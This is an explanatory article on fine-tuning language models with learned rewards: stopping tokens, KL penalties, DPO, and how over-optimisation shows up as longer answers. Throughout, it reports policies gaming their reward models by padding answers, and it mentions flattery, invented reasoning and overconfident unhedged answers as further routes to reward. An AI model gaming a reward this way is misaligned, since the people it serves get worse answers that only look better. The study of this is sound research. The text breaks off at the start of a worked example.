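# Over-optimising a learned reward: how fine-tuned language models drift in length and in when they stop

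## How a language model ends an answer, and how it is trained on a learned reward

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who will use it. They often do this by training a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and rewarding the language model for answers that the second model scores highly. This score is called a learned reward. It only partly matches people's real preferences, so the language model can keep gaining reward after its answers have stopped improving, which researchers call over-optimisation. Often the answers also get longer, sometimes until they reach a length limit, and occasionally they shrink to nothing. Explaining these changes requires knowing how a model ends an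 answer and exactly what the training maximises.

### The stopping token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) defines a language model by the probability it assigns to a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. To produce an answer, software draws one token from the model's distribution for the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

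Nothing in this loop makes it stop, so the vocabulary includes a stopping token (also called EOS, for "end of sequence"), and the answer ends when the model draws it. Some models have several stopping tokens. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes a choice at every position between more content and the end. Standard presentations of hidden Markov models, an earlier kind of sequence model, had no stopping token, and researchers in language processing began to stress the need for one only in the late 1990s.

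The stopping probability is the probability, at a given position, that the next token ends the answer, summed over all stopping tokens. An answer of 200 tokens is one in which 199 draws in a row came out as "continue". If s(k) is the stopping probability at position k, the chance that an answer runs past position n is

(1 − s(1)) · (1 − s(2)) · … · (1 − s(n)).

Suppose the stopping probability s is the same at every position. The average length, counting the stopping token, is then 1/s, which is 100 tokens if s is 1% and 200 if s is 0.5%. This drop of half a percentage point doubles the average length, though it would be hard to notice at any single position. In a real model, s is near zero in mid-sentence and jumps where a text could reasonably end, but the probabilities of continuing still multiply from one position to the next.

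A language model is not always mathematically guaranteed to end its answer. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) examines pathological cases in which some probability "leaks" onto texts that never end, and proves that many popular families of model don't have this problem. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a sufficient condition: generation is certain to end if the stopping probabilities, each conditional on not having stopped earlier, add up to infinity. A stopping probability of 1/(k+1) at position k meets this condition, but with 1/(k+1)² the sum is finite and half of all answers would never end. In practice, developers set a token limit, and an answer that reaches it is cut off.

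Learning to predict where a text ends also affects what else a model learns. Newman and colleagues trained small networks on strings of nested brackets, with and without stopping tokens in the data, and tested them on strings ten times longer. The networks trained without stopping tokens scored between 0.86 and 0.98 at closing brackets correctly, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for those trained with them. The internal states of the networks trained with stopping tokens tracked position in the string, and this tracking failed beyond the lengths seen in training.

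### From pretraining to a reward model

A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The resulting distribution over text is called the pretrained prior. It captures how documents continue but is a poor guide to how an assistant should reply.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token training to example answers. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a team of about 40 contractors and a supervised set of about 13,000 prompts. Each example answer normally ends with a stopping token, so the model learns where answers finish.

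A model can easily fail to learn when to stop. Software processes examples in batches of equal length and fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens, which the training ignores. Many programmers use the stopping token as padding. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) advise against this in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, because the training then ignores the genuine stopping token as well, and the model often carries on without stopping. Such a model gives overlong answers even before it is trained on a reward.

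Then come the preferences. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and people say which they like better; InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine at a time. Developers take a copy of the supervised model, replace its final layer with one that puts out a single number, and fit that number to the judgements. The result is a reward model, and r(x, y) is its score for answer y to prompt x. The link between scores and judgements is the Bradley-Terry formula:

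P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance of preference, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting consists of minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over the collected pairs. Only differences count, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and developers fix the zero point by hand. The InstructGPT team set it so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

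InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose judgements were in the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. On ordinary answers, then, the learned reward predicts a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller does. These figures don't measure how well it predicts choices between answers unlike any that the labellers saw, which a policy may produce as it is trained to increase the reward.

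Huang and colleagues read the reward only at the stopping token, because the values at other positions are meaningless (and nearly always negative). An answer without a stopping token has no defined score, so their training program gives it a fixed score of −1.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The language model is now called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. It starts as a copy of the supervised model.

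Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of two algorithms that recur in this literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. PPO takes the ratio of each token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced it, and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band around 1, typically 0.8 to 1.2. This makes it safe to train on the same batch of answers several times. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected reward, and the policy learns from the difference between the actual reward and that estimate.

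*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this saves the memory another model would take. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the original work), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It credits every token in an answer with the resulting value. According to *OR Else* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 later used GRPO at larger scale to train reasoning.

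PPO's band limits how far the policy moves from its own previous version. It does not limit the distance from the starting point, since many small steps can add up to a long walk. For that, developers add a penalty to the objective. For each prompt, training maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ ref).

Here π is the policy, ref is the reference model (a frozen copy for measuring how far the policy drifts), and β (beta) is the weight on the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy drift further. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)) over answers y that the policy gives to a prompt x. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

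Take a single position with two outcomes. The reference model stops with probability 0.20 and continues with probability 0.80; the policy stops with 0.05 and continues with 0.95. Then

KL = 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.80) = −0.069 + 0.163 = 0.094 nats.

Swapping the two models gives a KL of 0.140, so the order matters. The KL is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the reference model, but it stays finite if the policy drops an outcome that the reference model could produce.

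The log-ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Whole-response KL is the expected value of this sum, and per-token KL averages it over the tokens, so 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens gives a whole-response KL of 10 nats. The two are easy to confuse, and algorithms differ in which they use. The PPO set-up in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the reward only at the last token but applies a KL penalty at every token. GRPO puts the KL term directly into the loss and averages it over each answer's tokens.

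*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of Reddit summaries, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty coefficient, beta, but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, so in some experiments they adjusted beta during training to hit a target KL, such as 8 nats.

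### The optimum of the objective

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or shares it among several that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form. The derivation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in full, takes a few lines. For one prompt x, the objective is the policy's average of

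r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)).

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, now of the average of

log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β = log( π(y|x) / (ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ).

The denominator on the right does not sum to 1 over all answers. Let Z(x) be its sum, and define

opt(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Multiplying the reference probability by exp(reward/beta) and dividing by the normalising constant Z(x) gives a probability distribution, opt. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π ‖ opt) − log Z(x), where π is the policy. The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is opt. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

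A toy example with only two possible answers, A and B, shows the effect of beta. The reference probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and B scores one point more than A.

| Beta | Factor on the odds of B | Optimal probability of B | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

Huang and colleagues trained with a beta of 0.05. At that value, one point of reward multiplies the odds by about 485 million. Betas from different projects are hard to compare because reward models use different scales, but at values like this the formula's optimum can be very far from the reference model. Training moves the model towards that optimum but may not reach it. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may not even be able to represent the optimum.

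### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β · log(opt(y|x) / ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it in practice. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Put the policy in the place of opt, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy:

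−log σ( β · log(π(preferred|x) / ref(preferred|x)) − β · log(π(rejected|x) / ref(rejected|x)) ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average of this loss over a fixed set of preference pairs. It needs no separate reward model and does not sample answers during training. The implicit reward of an answer is β · log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)). Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs in which the rejected answer currently has the higher implicit reward.

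The equivalence with the earlier objective holds at the optimum, but actual training runs can depart from it. Huang and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on the same pairs in the same order, at three sizes and with four random seeds. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the reward model on held-out comparisons every time. One cause they suspect is that a reward model learns only from the stopping token, while DPO's loss covers every token of an answer. They also saw the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers fall together. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between them. Since probabilities must sum to 1, the probability both answers lose goes to other answers, which may appear nowhere in the data.

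### Which model serves as the reference

In nearly all of this work, the reference model is the supervised model. DeepSeekMath describes this as the usual choice. Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised model whenever it is available and otherwise fit a substitute to the preferred answers. In their 2019 summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues instead penalised movement away from the pretrained model. DeepSeekMath's iterative version of GRPO also departs from the usual choice, resetting the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round.

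The KL penalty ties the policy directly to the supervised model, but only indirectly to the pretrained prior. Supervised fine-tuning has already moved the model some way from that prior, and the penalty does not reverse the move. Adding the two KL divergences does not bound the total, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. To repair losses on public language benchmarks, the InstructGPT team tied the policy more directly to the prior by adding a separate term that rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to pretraining text.

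The choice of reference model can matter a good deal for when the trained model stops. Huang and colleagues print several models' summaries of one Reddit post. The pretrained model's summary repeats itself and breaks off mid-sentence, while the supervised model's is a single sentence followed by a stopping token. A penalty for departing from the supervised model favours short, properly ended summaries like this one. If a padding mistake had left that model unable to stop, the same penalty would favour text that doesn't stop.

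## Over-optimisation, and why it so often shows up as length

Over-optimisation means training a policy past the point where its answers stop improving or start getting worse, while its score on the learned reward keeps rising. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Drift is the policy's distance from the reference model. Length inflation means that answers get longer without a matching gain in quality. Over-optimisation requires some drift, since an unchanged policy gives unchanged answers. But a policy can also improve as it drifts, and it can get worse while its answers stay the same length or shrink.

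### Cases that keep the ideas apart

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained two models on 13,000 open-ended prompts with a current reward model and no constraint on length. The smaller one, Qwen3-4B, raised its average score on three benchmarks from 20.5 to 32.0. Its answers, including the reasoning before them, grew by 11%, from 3,792 tokens to 4,207. The larger one, GLM-4.7-Flash, raised its score from 43.0 to 60.3, and its answers grew by 10%. Both models drifted from their original behaviour, and on average the drift was an improvement.

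It did worse, however, on IFBench, a test of instruction following, where Qwen3-4B fell from 29.2 to 26.9 and GLM-4.7-Flash from 53.0 to 40.1. Training can therefore go too far for one purpose while still helping with another, so a claim of over-optimisation means little unless it names the quality being measured.

The same experiment shows that length inflation is distinct from over-optimisation. Weng and colleagues repeated the training with a bonus for shorter answers among those that scored well. Qwen3-4B then used 32% fewer tokens and scored 32.3, slightly higher than before. The first policy's answers were therefore much longer than necessary, even though its average score had risen greatly.

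Over-optimisation can also come with shorter answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The mean answer was 204 tokens long with no penalty and 170 with the largest. Between the same two settings, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty had left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalised reward made the model less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident than it was before training. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers as confident ones. They use "over-optimisation"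 only for unedited rewards and call their finding "reward bias substitution", but it is also over-optimisation under the broader definition used here.

Some learned rewards do not favour length. In a side experiment in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness alone. Its scores fell as answers got longer, probably because refusals are short and harmless. PPO on this reward did not lengthen the answers, but they eventually became strange. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists long-windedness as one of several ways for a policy to gain reward without gaining quality, along with flattery and invented reasoning.

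### The gold and proxy experiment

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires measuring true quality throughout training, but human judgements cost too much to collect at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Only the proxy's scores guided the optimisation, so the researchers could track the gold score at every stage without influencing the result.

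They optimised with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, software draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This selection also changes the distribution of answers. The new distribution's whole-response KL from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

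Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL, and found that two simple formulas fit it well. With a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, they are

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d).

Both curves start at zero, which is the original model's average score, then rise to a peak and fall. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the formulas hold far enough past the peak, all the gain is gone at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope.

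Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, the constant a hardly changed with proxy size, while b shrank steadily. As b shrinks, the peak moves outwards quickly, because each increase of 1 in a/b puts it 2.7 times as far away in d. More training data for the proxy also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both.

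Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. A heavier penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, much like stopping the run early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

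The experiment also shows why KL distance is a poor way to compare over-optimisation between methods. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, yet its peak gold score was higher. KL alone would have made the better policy look more over-optimised. Within a single method, KL still tracks the rise and fall of the gold score well.

The "gold" model has faults of its own. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The experiment does not measure any gap between gold scores and what people want. The proxies also share the gold model's architecture, so their mistakes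 may resemble its mistakes more than a person's.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how the proxy's training data limits the gain. In a simplified model, they prove that the true gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL the policy may spend, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among answers, and p is the chance that a given answer is a candidate for a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more distance cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it only slowly. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 24%.

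In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, though a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. The experiments used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so nobody yet knows whether the same law holds when a policy is trained.

### Two causes of a misleading score

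Random error in the proxy would not produce these curves. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true score, given a proxy score c, is then

c · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

When the true score and the proxy's error have equal variance, answers with a proxy score of 2 have a true score of 1 on average, and answers with a proxy score of 4 have a true score of 2. The true score rises only half as fast as the proxy score, but it still rises. A gold score that falls while the proxy score rises therefore needs another explanation, and length illustrates two explanations that people often confuse.

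One cause of longer outputs is a bias in the preference data. Informative answers tend to be long, and people prefer them, so longer answers win more of the comparisons. Some labellers may also be impressed by length itself. A reward model trained on their choices learns to reward length, and a policy can then raise its score by adding words that carry no information. This error affects ordinary answers like those the labellers saw.

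The other is a score that goes wrong on answers unlike any in the data. Perhaps longer was better for every answer the labellers compared, because none ran past 300 tokens. The reward model extends the trend to 1,000 tokens, where it no longer holds. The labels are right and the reward model is accurate on all the data, so the problem begins only when the policy produces answers unlike those the labellers compared. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main reason the gold score falls. They also report that, in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, policies gave very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

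The two causes need different fixes. If the data favours length, collecting more of it in the same way will not help. If the reward model is extrapolating, people can label the policy's new answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate from their fitted curve that splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b · d · log k to the final gold score. The term in a, which would include the effect of biased data, does not change. The estimate assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up.

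The causes also differ in how easily a test can reveal them. A developer can find a bias in ordinary answers by examining a fixed set of comparisons, but has to look at the trained policy's own answers to find a failure of extrapolation. Lamparth and colleagues prove a related result about corrections to a reward. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model, so that every possible score on a fixed test set is the same in all four, even if the tester knows the true reward. After training on the corrected reward, the policy is better than before the correction in some cases and worse in others.

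### How much of the reward gain is length

A policy can easily lengthen its answers by slightly lowering its probability of stopping at each position. Reward models also seem to pick up on length easily. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between score and length across 4,000 answers, using a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers had noticed for years that answers get longer during this kind of training, but according to Singhal and colleagues, they mostly dismissed it as a side effect of PPO.

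Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement came from length. They trained reward models and policies, all based on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack has technical questions from StackExchange, with preferences based on upvotes instead of labellers' judgements. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, one of them after being instructed to be unhelpful or something similar.

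To hold length fixed, they sorted the answers by length into 20-token bins and compared the reward before and after PPO within each bin. They also trained a second set of policies with a reward based only on length, which was highest at a chosen target and fell off evenly on either side. A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, then compared each policy's answers with those of the supervised model.

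| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at fixed length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same, with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
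| Win rate over the supervised model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT rests on little data in most bins, because few answers after PPO were as short as the supervised model's. The run with a stronger penalty has more overlap and gives 15.1%, which is probably the better figure but still means that about 85% of the gain came from length. Stack's result looks better partly because its answers could not get much longer. The software cut answers off at about 256 tokens, and an average of 257 means that nearly every answer reached the limit.

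A further comparison shows that the judges in the last two rows were responding to more than length. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons with ordinary supervised answers, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. RLCD showed the same pattern. When the researchers removed the KL penalty from the length-only training, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. They guess that the penalty prevents repetition, which is improbable under the reference model, so the policy must fill the extra space with description. On this evidence, training for length under a KL penalty improves answers somewhat, and the learned rewards added almost nothing more that the judges could see.

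### Where the preference for length comes from

Singhal and colleagues then changed one part of the process at a time to find the source, beginning with the reinforcement learning. Tripling the weight on the KL penalty shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the policy won only 45% of its comparisons with the standard one. Rescaling the rewards gave 128 tokens and a 49% win rate. Leaving long answers out of the training batches gave similar figures on WebGPT, but made training fail on the other two datasets. A direct penalty on length failed on WebGPT and Stack. In every run that worked, the answers were still longer than the supervised model's, and the learned reward ended up lower than in the standard run.

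Changes to the reward model had more varied effects. One was to balance the data so that, for any difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with the supervised model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy. On WebGPT the correlation also vanished, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Another change was to add mismatched pairs, in which the rejected answer belongs to a different question. This weakened the correlation on all three datasets without hurting accuracy, but the resulting policies beat the standard one only on Stack.

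From these results, Singhal and colleagues conclude that the reward model is the main source of the problem. The success on Stack supports this, since no change to the reinforcement learning worked nearly as well. The scores also rose with length on the supervised model's own answers, before any training on the reward, which is also evidence that extrapolation was not the only cause. Extrapolation may still have contributed, because the trained policies' answers were longer than the average answer in the data (230 tokens against 169 on WebGPT, and 94 against 45 on RLCD). Without a gold model, the experiment cannot measure how much each cause contributed.

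The imbalance in the data does not explain the bias by itself either. WebGPT has the smallest imbalance of the three, with the longer answer preferred in 55.7% of pairs, yet its reward model had the strongest correlation with length, 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs it stayed near zero, meaning the model had learned almost nothing from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs where the model was confident and right, and the shorter one where it was confident and wrong. The model had mainly learned the labels' weak tendency to favour longer answers, apparently because little else in the data was easy to learn. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate.

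The same three datasets lengthened answers under DPO too, which has no separate reward model to blame.

### Reward models since 2025

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a widely used ranking, on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. The oldest model, from 2023, did no better than chance at choosing the concise correct answer over the incorrect one, but it chose the wordy correct answer over the incorrect one much more often. Several of the newer models were instead less likely to choose the correct answer when it was wordy.

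Other figures from the same work seem to contradict this. Across a general benchmark, the correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for the oldest model and still 0.27 for the leading one, even though the leading one gives wordy mathematics lower scores. But these figures pool answers to many prompts, and some prompts may invite answers that are both longer and better. A policy in training gains from length only if longer answers score higher than shorter answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation averaged about 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for the three that Singhal and colleagues trained in 2023. This is a large fall, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and sampled answers.

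The choice of measure affects whether a length correction appears to work. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the effect of length from a batch of scored answers and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues applied this correction to the same five reward models, the average pooled correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the four newer models all then scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them the new bias was stronger than the original.

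Length bias has become weaker and less uniform, then, but it has not gone away. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test made of cases in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length as one of several surface features that can raise a score, along with paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks. The 10% growth that Weng and colleagues report is much smaller than the 130% that Singhal and colleagues saw on WebGPT. Answers still grew, even though Weng and colleagues used the leading reward model from the tests by Fein and colleagues, which gives wordy mathematics lower scores.

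### Longer answers are sometimes better

An answer that covers more of the question has to be longer, so a reward model that ignored length completely would ignore something people care about. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary reward model agreed with the labels 62.2% of the time on WebGPT data. Two methods that suppress the effect of length lowered this to 59.1% and 57.9%. The paper's own method, which lets the weight on length depend on the prompt, reached 63.2%. The paper also reports that the correlation between people's ratings and length varied from one online forum to another, so a single correction for all prompts is bound to be wrong for some of them.

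In contrast, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports that its length correction raised scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 points across 33 models. The two results are compatible if the tests favour length to different degrees. The WebGPT labels slightly favour longer answers, so a reward model that ignores length loses information that helps predict them, whether or not length reflects quality. Because the labels themselves may be biased, agreement with them can't show whether correcting for length makes a reward model better at judging quality.

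AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, uses a language model as a judge to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, and developers found that they could raise their win rate by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a logistic regression that, as *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting that difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that the uncorrected win rate rewarded length more than human voters do.

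Controlling for length does not fully remove its effect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed only the target length given to one model, and the model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29%. If an answer is better because it contains more, comparing at equal length also removes that improvement along with the padding. A length-controlled score measures how well a model uses a given length, but gives little information about how long the answer should have been.

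Still, length-controlled scores are evidence against the extra length. Fein and colleagues removed the direction that corresponds to wordiness from each reward model's internal activations, then used the edited models to choose the best of 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. The length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five reward models.

Ordinary comparisons can also be informative when the shorter answers win. Bu and colleagues trained policies on each of their rewards and had GPT-4o compare the results. The policy trained on the ordinary reward averaged 261 tokens. It beat a 125-token policy, trained on balanced data, by 45% to 25% with the rest tied, so cutting length indiscriminately made the answers worse. But it lost by 28% to 37% to the policy trained on the prompt-dependent reward, which averaged 228 tokens. The supervised model's answers averaged 198 tokens and lost to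 the 261-token policy by 16% to 50%. Some of the growth from 198 tokens may well have been useful, but the last 33 tokens, from 228 to 261, were not needed for better answers. Bu and colleagues also report that some combinations of model and dataset showed no exploitation of length in preliminary experiments.

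## What a reward that favours length does to the probability of stopping

When a policy's answers get longer, its average stopping probability must have fallen at some positions. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective shows how far it falls for any reward, and how strong a reward for length must be before it outweighs the penalty altogether and only the token limit ends an answer.

### Stopping as a hazard

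The stopping probability is a hazard, the term in survival statistics for the chance that something ends now, given that it has lasted until now. Du and colleagues calculate one figure per position for a whole model by averaging the stopping probability at position t over all the texts the model could have written up to there without stopping, weighting each text by its probability. Because the chances of continuing multiply from one position to the next, small changes in the hazard compound. Cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.9% at every position raises the share of answers that run past 500 tokens from 0.66% to 1.09%.

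*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes text generation as a chain of decisions in which the model receives its whole reward when it produces the stopping token. Stopping therefore fixes the reward at the score of the text so far, which further tokens could have raised or lowered.

### The stopping probability at the optimum

As derived earlier, an answer's probability at the optimum is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by a constant Z. The probability of stopping at a given point follows from this in two steps. Let p be the text so far.

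The optimum's total probability for all answers that begin with p is ref(p) · E[exp(r/β)] / Z, where ref(p) is the reference model's probability of writing p and E is an average over the ways in which the reference model would finish the answer from there. Only one of those answers ends right at p, and its probability is ref(p) · (old stopping probability) · exp(r(p)/β) / Z. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

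new stopping probability = old stopping probability · exp(r(p)/β) / E[exp(r/β)].

Define the soft value of the position as V(p) = β · log E[exp(r/β)]. Then

log(new stopping probability / old stopping probability) = (r(p) − V(p)) / β.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive a formula of this kind for every token. A token's log-ratio is its reward plus the soft value after it minus the soft value before it, all divided by β. The soft value after a stopping token is zero, so for that token the formula reduces to the one above.

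The stopping probability rises where ending now scores more than the soft value of the position, and falls where it scores less. The soft value lies between the average reward the reference model would get from this position and the highest reward it could reach. It is close to the average when β is large and close to the highest when β is small.

Suppose the reference model stops at some position with probability 0.20, and the answer would then score 1.0. If the model continues, half of its answers score 1.2 and half score 0.8, so the average is also 1.0. With a β of 1, the optimal stopping probability is 0.197, almost the same as the reference model's. With a β of 0.1, it is 0.062. The optimal policy favours the higher-scoring continuations, so at a small β an uncertain continuation is worth more than its average score.

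Similarly, the optimum's share of answers with n tokens is proportional to the reference model's share times the average of exp(r/β) over answers of that length. Long answers therefore become more common if their rewards are higher on average, or if their rewards have the same average but vary more.

### A worked example

In this simplified example, which doesn't match how real text behaves, the reference model stops with the same probability, h = 0.005, at every token, so its answers average 200 tokens, counting the stopping token. The reward depends only on length, at c points per token.

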